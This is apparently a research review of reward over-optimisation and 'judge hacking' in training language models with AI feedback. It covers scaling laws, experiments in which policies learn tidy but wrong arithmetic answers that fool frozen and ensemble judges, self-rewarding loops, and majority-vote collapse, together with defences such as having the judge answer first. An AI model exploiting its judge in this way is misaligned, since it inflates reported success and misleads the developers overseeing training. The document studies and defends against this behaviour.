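Correct answers from outside remove systematic mistakes more reliably. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge, first on GPT-4o's written judgements that agreed with known labels. The model then scored 87.7% on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 86.7% for GPT-4o. Next they trained it on questions where GPT-4o had been wrong or inconsistent, using the known labels to separate good judgements from bad ones. This second stage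 raised its score by five points, to 92.7%.

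## How training exploits the judge's mistakes

A judge's error rate depends on which answers it grades, and training changes those answers. Suppose a judge at first accepts 10% of a policy's wrong answers. Training makes the accepted mistakes more common and the rejected ones rarer. After a few hundred updates, the judge may accept half of the policy's wrong answers, even though its parameters and its accuracy on a fixed test set have not changed.

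This can lead to over-optimisation, in which further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a policy can also exploit a judge in a way that raises its score but leaves its true quality unchanged. The term "reward hacking" covers both cases.

### Noise, bias and over-optimisation

Random mistakes do not normally cause a decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy $\hat X=X+Z$, where $X$ is the true quality of an answer and $Z$ is independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score $\hat x$ is

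$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, choosing answers that score 2 points higher raises true quality by 1 point. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

A constant error in the judge's scores does no harm. Wahi points out that a judge that adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly.

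A judge may also measure the wrong thing from the start. If it rewards confidence when its developers wanted accuracy, training may make answers more confident without making them more accurate. In over-optimisation, the judge's scores track quality well in the policy's early answers but poorly in its later ones. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model learns to prefer length. Training the policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length no longer improves them.

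### The scaling laws

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need the true reward at every stage of training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

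They measured the distance between the optimised policy and the starting policy by $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence follows from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The gold reward $R$, counted from the starting policy's average, fitted these two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

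Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality would rise if the proxy stayed reliable, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower quality as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues attribute the $\beta$ term mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d^*=\alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, quality peaks at $d^*=2$, or 4 nats, with a gain of 1. Reaching this peak takes about 147 samples per prompt. The gain falls back to zero at $d=4$, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

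For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so quality peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gain is $\beta d^*$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the peak is at $d^*\approx2.7$, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain there is about 1.36. The gain falls to zero at about 55 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started. Reinforcement learning reaches such distances much more easily than best-of-$n$ because each update starts from the result of the last one.

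Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so training against them could go further before quality fell. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the same reward model but reached its peak at almost the same distance.

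One prompt in the experiment was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge". With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy scored the tornado at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. With 30,000 samples, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole that lets water in, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model therefore made mistakes too, but the experiment could not count them because it used the gold score as the truth.

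In RLAIF the judge plays the role of the gold model, and the scaling laws describe how long the reward model remains a good substitute for the judge. Developers can cheaply reduce the error from this substitution by asking the judge for more labels, or for fresh labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final reward, assuming that the coefficients stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up. With the sample coefficients above, four rounds would add about 1.9 at the distance where the single-round reward peaked. But fresh labels from the same judge don't correct the judge's own errors.

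### What later work confirmed and changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given number of comparisons can take a policy. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats is at most

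$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that would suit a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, the second quantity is 8.7, so a policy that moves more than 8.7 nats cannot gain anything from the extra distance and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the largest possible gain by only 12%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model fitted the predicted relationship closely. Cheap labels are therefore a smaller advantage for RLAIF than they seem.

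Over-optimisation also occurs in training without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the over-optimisation formula from reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

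Results are less regular in experiments that use language models as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), some policies were trained under small judges that gave a verdict without reasoning. These policies earned high scores from those judges but very low scores from a much larger gold judge. When the small judges reasoned first, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell less, but they still fell.

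*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for creative writing. Its reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with verdict-only judges were better in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961 rating points. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end. The gold judge also gave verdicts without reasoning and had the same kind of training as the verdict-only judges, so it may have shared their mistakes. A follow-up with a different gold judge was inconclusive.

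The disagreement leaves open whether reasoning makes a judge safer to train against, but it supports Raychev and colleagues' broader point that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to its usefulness in training. They also found that larger judges helped, even when the judge was already larger than the model being trained.

### A hidden check on the judge

In most of these experiments, the ground truth came from another model. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, preprint, July 2026) instead used school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, where a program can check each final answer against the known one. Training did not use the results of this check, and neither the policy nor the judge saw them.

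The main experiment used Qwen3-4B as both policy and judge. For each of 128 training questions, the model wrote four answers and scored them without a reference solution. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the process once. The model had to answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. These restrictions kept its accuracy low on questions it could otherwise mostly solve, which left many wrong answers that a faulty judge could reward.

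On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, but actual accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, averaged over three runs. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have thought training had worked. In longer runs of five rounds, tested on 128 questions, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy showed no statistically significant change.

Zhou describes one model that writes, judges and learns, so the judge presumably changed along with the policy. The paper does not say which version gave the 94%, and a judge that had merely become more lenient could produce the same rise. To rule this out, Zhou had frozen copies of the starting models judge the trained policies' wrong answers. These frozen judges accepted many more wrong answers than before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. Judges from other model families, which had played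 no part in the training, also accepted more. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted before and after training.

| Policy | Judge | State of the judge | Test questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Its starting version | Frozen | 128 | 65 | 89 |
| Qwen3-8B | Its starting version | Frozen | 128 | 44 | 93 |
| Qwen3-14B | Its starting version | Frozen | 128 | 60 | 89 |
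| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Not stated | 1,319 | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Frozen | 1,319 | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B (Google) | Frozen | 1,319 | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | Frozen | 1,319 | 48 | 57 |

### The judge-truth gap

Zhou calls the difference between the judge's pass rate and actual accuracy the judge-truth gap. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false-positive rate, and FNR its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge passes the right answers it does not reject and the wrong answers it accepts, so its pass rate is

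$$p=a(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR}-a\,\mathrm{FNR}$$

Before training, the policy's accuracy was 0.209, and the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. The formula gives $0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036=0.507$, which equals the difference Zhou reports between the pass rate and the accuracy. After training, the accuracy was 0.202, and the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of right ones, so the formula gives 0.716. Zhou reports 0.735, but that figure is an average over three runs, whereas the error rates come from the run with the smallest effect.

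Before training began, the judge passed far more answers than were right. Self-training widened this gap from 0.51 to 0.74, so most of the final gap was already present.

Since the false positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed $1-a$, the policy's error rate. When Zhou let the 4-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its accuracy on a related test was about 84%, and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, accuracy was 89% and the gap was slightly negative, because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

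The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In the 84% case, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept. Such a judge would do little to help eliminate the policy's remaining mistakes.

### Was the judge to blame?

To test whether accuracy had stayed flat because the training was too short, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answer and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the judge's pass rate stayed in line with it. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not change. The judge's reward therefore caused the inflated pass rate, but the control also shows that such short training could not have improved accuracy much with either reward.

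The judge's verdicts contained useful information at the start. If its initial error rates had been the same for every question, discarding the rejected answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%. Training achieved none of this gain. A positive generation-verification gap before training therefore does not guarantee that the policy will improve.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning and separate judges, all frozen. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. Each judge read a GSM8K question and a solution and answered yes or no, without writing out any reasoning. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new questions never rose by more than 4 points, which is about the uncertainty of the test. These are some of the results after 150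 steps:

| Source of reward | Policy size | Accuracy (%) | Answers the judge accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5 billion | 33 → 2 | 62 → 100 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5 billion | 33 → 21 | 59 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5 billion | 33 → 25 | 57 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 billion | 33 → 33 | 47 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5 billion | 61 → 61 | 66 → 78 |
| Known correct answers | 0.5 billion | 33 → 32 | none |
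| Known correct answers | 1.5 billion | 61 → 65 | none |

On a larger test, rewarding correct answers raised the bigger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its failure to improve under them. The smaller policy did not detectably improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so its flat results under the Qwen2.5 7B judge are little evidence of that judge's quality. But it lost most of its accuracy under the three judges that were worst at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and between 3 and 12 points under the other three.

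Accuracy on the training samples did rise in 11 of the 12 combinations, but this was because the policy gave its usual answer more consistently. This effect is called sharpening, and it can easily look like learning. The training samples were generated by choosing between tokens with some randomness. When Wang instead took the most likely token at each step, accuracy barely changed during training in the four combinations checked.

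These results differ from those of Simonds and colleagues, whose policies improved under judges without reference solutions. The judges' initial errors may explain much of the difference. Simonds and colleagues' judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers on the simpler integrals, while Zhou's accepted 65% before training started. Simonds and colleagues also saw exploitation with some judging prompts, so the same method can either improve a policy or teach it to exploit the judge.

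Exploitation does not occur in every run. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. The main study also has considerable limits. It used one kind of problem, few training questions, and a policy that was not allowed to reason. The judge could write at most 256 tokens, and its response format put the score before the explanation, so it probably scored each answer without working through the problem.

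The programming experiments answer some of these objections. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason at length and write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then choose among them by its own judgement. Neither the policy nor the judge was trained during the experiment. As the number of candidate programs rose from 1 to 16, the gap grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection alone was enough to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the policy's reasoning did not prevent it.

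### Mistakes that fool several judges

An ensemble uses several judges so that one can catch a wrong answer that another accepts. In the strictest version, the policy earns a reward only if every judge accepts its answer. If three judges each independently accept half of the wrong answers, only one wrong answer in eight gets through. But if they all accept the same half, the ensemble is no better than any one of them.

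Zhou found that judges fall between these extremes. In the run with the smallest effect, an ensemble of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. After training, there were 581 wrong answers that all three judges accepted, compared with about 497 if their errors had been independent. Llama, the strictest judge, would have accepted 57% on its own, so adding the other two lowered the rate by only about two percentage points.

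Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds to the same signal of plausibility, $s$, which varies between wrong answers. Suppose judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which rises with $s$ and has the average $\bar q_i$ over all wrong answers. For three judges,

$$\text{average of }\,q_1(s)\,q_2(s)\,q_3(s)\;\ge\;\bar q_1\,\bar q_2\,\bar q_3.$$

The left side is the false-positive rate of the strictest ensemble, and the right side is the rate it would have if the judges were independent. No voting rule can remove a mistake that looks right to every judge. The argument depends on the judges sharing a signal, and it would fail if one judge checked something the others did not, such as the arithmetic.

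Training against the ensemble selected for the judges' shared mistakes instead of blocking them. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. A Qwen3-14B judge outside the ensemble went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

Some other evidence shows weaker transfer between judges. The share of wrong answers that Llama accepted rose by only 9 points after training against Qwen. Zhou also reports that Llama became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but slightly more than half of that decline came from rejecting more right answers. Wang showed a small Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, and those that had fooled the stronger ones only partly fooled it. Judges from different families make many of the same mistakes, but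 not all.

### Plausible errors instead of gibberish

gwern had predicted that a from-scratch student would discover a very specific string of gibberish that its judge happened to like. The policies in these experiments mostly learned something more ordinary. Zhou's accepted wrong answers were cleanly laid out, shorter on average than before training, and wrong in their arithmetic. In an example from Wang, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy works out each number correctly, adds them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepts the result.

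The difference probably comes from where the policy starts. A pretrained policy already writes fluent solutions, many of them wrong. If the judge accepts most of the wrong ones, small changes in its output are enough to raise the policy's score. A random student starts by writing meaningless strings, so it would first encounter the judge's mistakes about those. None of these experiments trained such a student, so they do not refute gwern's prediction. Other research has shown that language-model judges can also give high scores to text with no content.

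Plausible errors are in one respect a more serious problem than gibberish, because they are harder to catch. Anyone who reads a few samples will notice gibberish, but someone has to redo the arithmetic to find a wrong sum in a tidy solution.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual precaution in RLHF is a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping, since the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

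Early stopping works if true quality rises before it falls and if someone can tell when it has peaked. The proxy reward keeps rising after the peak, so finding the peak requires an independent measure of quality, such as human ratings or known answers, which a loop restricted to AI feedback doesn't have. In Zhou's and Wang's experiments, true quality hardly rose at all. Stopping early would have prevented the collapse of Wang's small policy from 33% to 2%, but it would not have produced a better policy.

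A KL penalty also offers little protection against mistakes that the policy already makes often. Suppose the judge accepts 72% of the policy's answers to every question, as Zhou's did on average. The policy could reach a 100% pass rate by no longer giving the other 28%, which would put its KL divergence from the original policy at only $\log(1/0.72)\approx0.33$ nats. A penalty heavy enough to prevent this would also prevent most useful learning. Zhou's experiment used DPO, which has a built-in restraint on how far the policy moves, and the pass rate still rose to 94%.

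### Stronger judges and debate

Larger judges are harder to exploit, at least within one family. In Wang's experiments, the larger of two judges from the same family always ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Across families, size was a poor predictor of how easily a judge could be exploited. With the smaller policy, training closed 37% of the gap between the Qwen 7B judge's initial false-positive rate and 100%, compared with 67% for Llama 8B and 85% for OLMo-2 7B.

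A bootstrap depends on whether a judge of fixed strength becomes easier to exploit as the policy improves. According to Wang, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concludes that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang's own results suggest that the judge's absolute strength matters more than its strength relative to the policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy exploited a 3-billion-parameter judge sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy exploited a 7-billion-parameter one, even though the 3-billion-parameter judge was larger relative to its policy. But Wang tested only 12 combinations of policy and judge, which were too few to separate the two explanations, and the judge was smaller than the policy in only one of them.

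In the debate paper's remedy, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and the first replies before the judge decides. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a capable critic can reduce the share of wrong answers a judge accepts. The remedy depends on a critic that can find the error and a judge that can recognise a valid criticism.

### Making the judge answer first

The most effective defence in Zhou's experiments was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. Simply telling Qwen3-4B to solve the problem again before scoring left its false-positive rate at 0.719. Requiring it to write down its answer first, with the policy's answer still visible, lowered the rate to 0.012. Llama improved similarly.

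When answers are numbers, a judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions, which was about 7% here. The rule also worked as a training reward. In three runs, a judge that solved each problem before seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy no longer learned to exploit the judge, but it did not learn much arithmetic either, so accuracy stayed roughly flat.

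Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer biases the judge towards it. Another possible explanation is that the rule forces the judge to do the calculation, which its ordinary response format did not. The experiments do not fully separate the two effects.

The defence also needs a judge that can solve the problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them as the judge, when it could reason, but about 20% as the policy, with its reasoning suppressed. That is an unusually large advantage for a judge over a policy when both are the same model. In the programming experiment, having the judge commit to a solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, which got most of the problems wrong, the gap rose from 0.59 to 0.64.

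The rule has another drawback for a model meant to surpass its judge, because a judge that accepts only its own answers rejects every correct answer it could not have found. This gives up the advantage that checking is easier than solving. GPT-4o's verdicts helped Simonds and colleagues' policy even though GPT-4o was the weaker solver. If GPT-4o had needed to solve each integral first, it would have rejected correct solutions to many of the harder ones. The rule also works only for answers that can be matched exactly, which excludes summaries, advice and conversation, where developers most often use AI feedback.

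## What happens when the model is its own judge, round after round

Most of the judges described so far stayed fixed while the policy learned. In self-judging, one model both writes the responses and judges them, so every round of training also changes the judge.

Writing a good answer and recognising one draw on much of the same knowledge, so a model that learns to write better may also judge better. But if one round of training makes the model judge more leniently or favour long answers more, the next round trains on those judgments and may strengthen the bias.

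### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early test in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started from the pretrained model Llama 2 70B and two sets of human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. One set contained 3,200 instructions with highly ranked answers, and the other contained 1,630 examples of judging answers. People had ranked those answers without explaining why, so a fine-tuned version of the model wrote the explanations and scores. The team kept only the judgments whose scores matched the order of the human rankings.

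The judging prompt tells the model to score each answer out of five by adding points. An answer earns one point for being relevant, a second for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. It earns a fourth for being clear, well organised and written as an AI assistant would write it, and a fifth for showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The model justifies its score in up to 100 words, then states the total. With this prompt, before it had seen any judging examples, the model ranked 65.1% of answer pairs in the same order as people did, but only 26.6% with a prompt that offered five quality levels as a multiple choice.

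In each round, a separate, fixed Llama 2 model wrote new instructions. The model in training wrote four answers to each, scored every answer three times and averaged the scores. The best and worst answers formed a preference pair for DPO, unless their scores tied. Of the paper's three iterations, the first was supervised fine-tuning on the human data, and only the other two used the model's own judgements, with 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

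| Measure | After human data | After one self-judged round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Pairs ordered as people ordered them (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School arithmetic, GSM8K (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments of answers to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. The answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped them win. In a small blind comparison on 50 instructions, the researchers also preferred the later models. Scores on several tests of knowledge and reasoning slipped, and gains in mathematics and logic were small. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

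The evidence that judging improved is weaker. Two self-judged rounds raised agreement with human rankings by 3 points, whereas training on human-derived judging examples had already raised it by 13.6. The test set had only 541 examples, so part of the 3-point gain may be chance. On another measure, how often people's favourite answer was one the model gave full marks, the judge improved in the first self-judged round but declined in the second.

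The loop also relied on an outside model to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, the team saved a checkpoint and had Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compare the checkpoint's answers with those of the previous one. This check might have caught a policy that had begun to exploit its own judge.

### Training the judge as well

In that experiment, the model's judging improved only as a side effect of training on answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up from Meta, Berkeley and New York University, trained judging directly by giving the model a third role. After writing and judging an answer, the model acts as a "meta-judge" that compares two of its own judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

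The team began with Llama 3 8B Instruct and fine-tuned it on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. For each of 5,000 instructions per round, the model wrote seven answers and judged each eleven times. For the answer whose scores varied most, the meta-judge compared the judgements in pairs, in both orders, and a Bradley-Terry fit ranked them from the results. The best and worst judgements formed one preference pair, and the best and worst answers another. To keep answers from getting longer, the team chose as the best answer the shortest of those scoring close to the top.

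The table compares this method with ordinary self-rewarding, with the length control applied to both. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Round | Training on answers only (%) | Training on judgements too (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

On Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests, the final scores were 27.3% and 29.1%, each with an uncertainty of about 2 points, so the advantage of training the judge is less certain there.

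The team trained the judge for only two rounds, because the meta-judge soon developed biases. At first the meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 98% of the time. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge also began to favour whichever judgement was presented first. In rounds 3 and 4 the team trained on answers alone, so the gain of 4 points in the last round did not come from further training of the judge.

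The model's agreement with human rankings rose in the early rounds, but the improvement did not last. When choosing between two ordinary answers, the final model agreed with GPT-4 57% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 64% when the model compared the best and worst of its seven answers. A mediocre judge can therefore still produce useful pairs by averaging many scores and using only the extremes, as long as its best and worst answers differ.

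### When good and bad answers converge

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how the difference between chosen and rejected answers changed over four rounds of self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini scored both answers in each round, so the scorer stayed the same. The gap between the two scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

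The mathematics of DPO shows why this matters. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$, where

$$\hat r=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\hat r)$ with respect to $\hat r$ is $-(1-\sigma(\hat r))$. The reference model does not depend on $\theta$, so the chain rule gives

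$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $1-\sigma(\hat r)$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales the update. The term in square brackets sets the update's direction, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. If the two answers are nearly the same, any change that makes one more likely makes the other more likely by almost as much, so the bracketed term is close to zero.

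The cancellation is easy to see in a simple model where each answer has a feature vector $\varphi(y)$ and the policy is $\pi_\theta(y)\propto e^{\theta\cdot\varphi(y)}$. Then $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\varphi(y)-\mathbb E[\varphi]$. The average $\mathbb E[\varphi]$ is the same for both answers, so it drops out and the bracket equals $\varphi(y_w)-\varphi(y_l)$. If the difference in features shrinks to a ninth of its size, so does the bracket. For a neural network, Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two answers' internal representations, if the gradient varies smoothly with the representation.

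They conclude that the gradient vanishes and training collapses. This goes a little further than their evidence, because the representations in their experiment moved closer together but did not become identical. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale small gradients, so training need not stop when the gradient shrinks. The shrinking score gap is probably more damaging. When the judge scores two answers almost equally, its choice between them is nearly random, and the resulting updates largely cancel out. This is close to gwern's explanation for why the gains stop.

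As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose taking the two answers from different stages of training. The rejected answer can come from the starting model, and the chosen one from a temporary next version of the model. Two rounds of this used about as much computation as four ordinary rounds and raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary rounds. The ordinary loop had therefore levelled off before the model had learned all it could from its own judgements.

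### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also reward itself without judging each solution. For questions with short final answers, it can sample several solutions and reward those that agree with the most common answer. gwern had called this "a trick that only works once". Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested it in continuous reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, sampling 32 solutions to each question. They recomputed the most common answer at every step from the model's latest solutions, so the rewarded answers changed as the model learned.

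The model's accuracy rose at first, roughly doubling at its peak on three sets of competition problems that it had not trained on. With two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of reinforcement learning on the correct answers. With the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, it reached about 75% of the accuracy achieved by training on the correct answers. Its accuracy there peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

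As accuracy fell, the reward jumped to its maximum, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. Eight sampled answers are enough to show why the reward permits this:

| Question | Correct answer | Eight sampled answers | Majority | Answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9 | 12 | Five, all correct |
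| B | 7 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 7, 7, 7, 5 | 4 | Four, all wrong |
| Any question, after collapse | Varies | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | All eight |

Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average reward more likely and answers with below-average reward less likely. On question A, the average reward is 0.625, so the correct answers get a weight of +0.375 and the others get −0.625. On question B, the average is 0.5. Each wrong 4 gets +0.5 and each correct 7 gets −0.5, so training makes the right answer less and less likely. A model that always answers 1 earns an average of 1, the highest possible. Every weight is then zero, so the reward no longer changes the model.

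Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on votes that the starting model cast once, before training. This run was about as accurate as the one that took new votes as the model improved, and much more stable. The new votes had therefore added little except the risk of collapse, which supports gwern's description. Training on the test questions without their answers gave a similar result. The trained model's majority vote was only slightly more accurate than the starting model's. Most of the benefit came from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

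Training only on the one-third of DAPO's questions where the votes agreed most also held off the collapse through three passes over the data, and it required no correct answers. Early stopping worked too, but it relied on an external signal, the correct answers to 1% of the questions.

### Confident mistakes

Question B shows a more general fault, which Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, call self-confirming reward bias. When a model is confident and wrong, a reward based on its confidence is also wrong, and training makes the model more confident. They describe the problem with three measures:

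- Noise is the average difference between the reward an answer received and the reward it deserved. On question B, the majority vote wrongly rewards four answers and wrongly withholds a reward from three, so the noise is 7/8. On question A it is zero.
- Coupling is 1 minus the average difference between the reward used in training and the reward the policy would have given itself. When a single model votes on its own answers, coupling is always 1.
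- Skew compares the ratio of missed rewards to undeserved ones with the ratio that even-handed errors would produce. Questions A and B together have three missed rewards and four undeserved ones, a ratio of 0.75. They also have eight correct and eight wrong answers, so even-handed errors would give a ratio of 1. The skew is −0.25, and the minus sign means that the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

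Tan and colleagues separated the effects by training a small Qwen model on arithmetic with correct rewards that they deliberately corrupted. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Coupling reinforced the majority answer, which helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

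They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO with different sources of reward and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics tests:

| Source of reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7 |
| The model's written verdicts | 13.4 |
| Share of samples giving the same answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with the majority | 33.0 |
| The model's own confidence | 33.7 |
| Vote of two models, with adjustments | 37.5 |
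| Correct answers | 38.9 |

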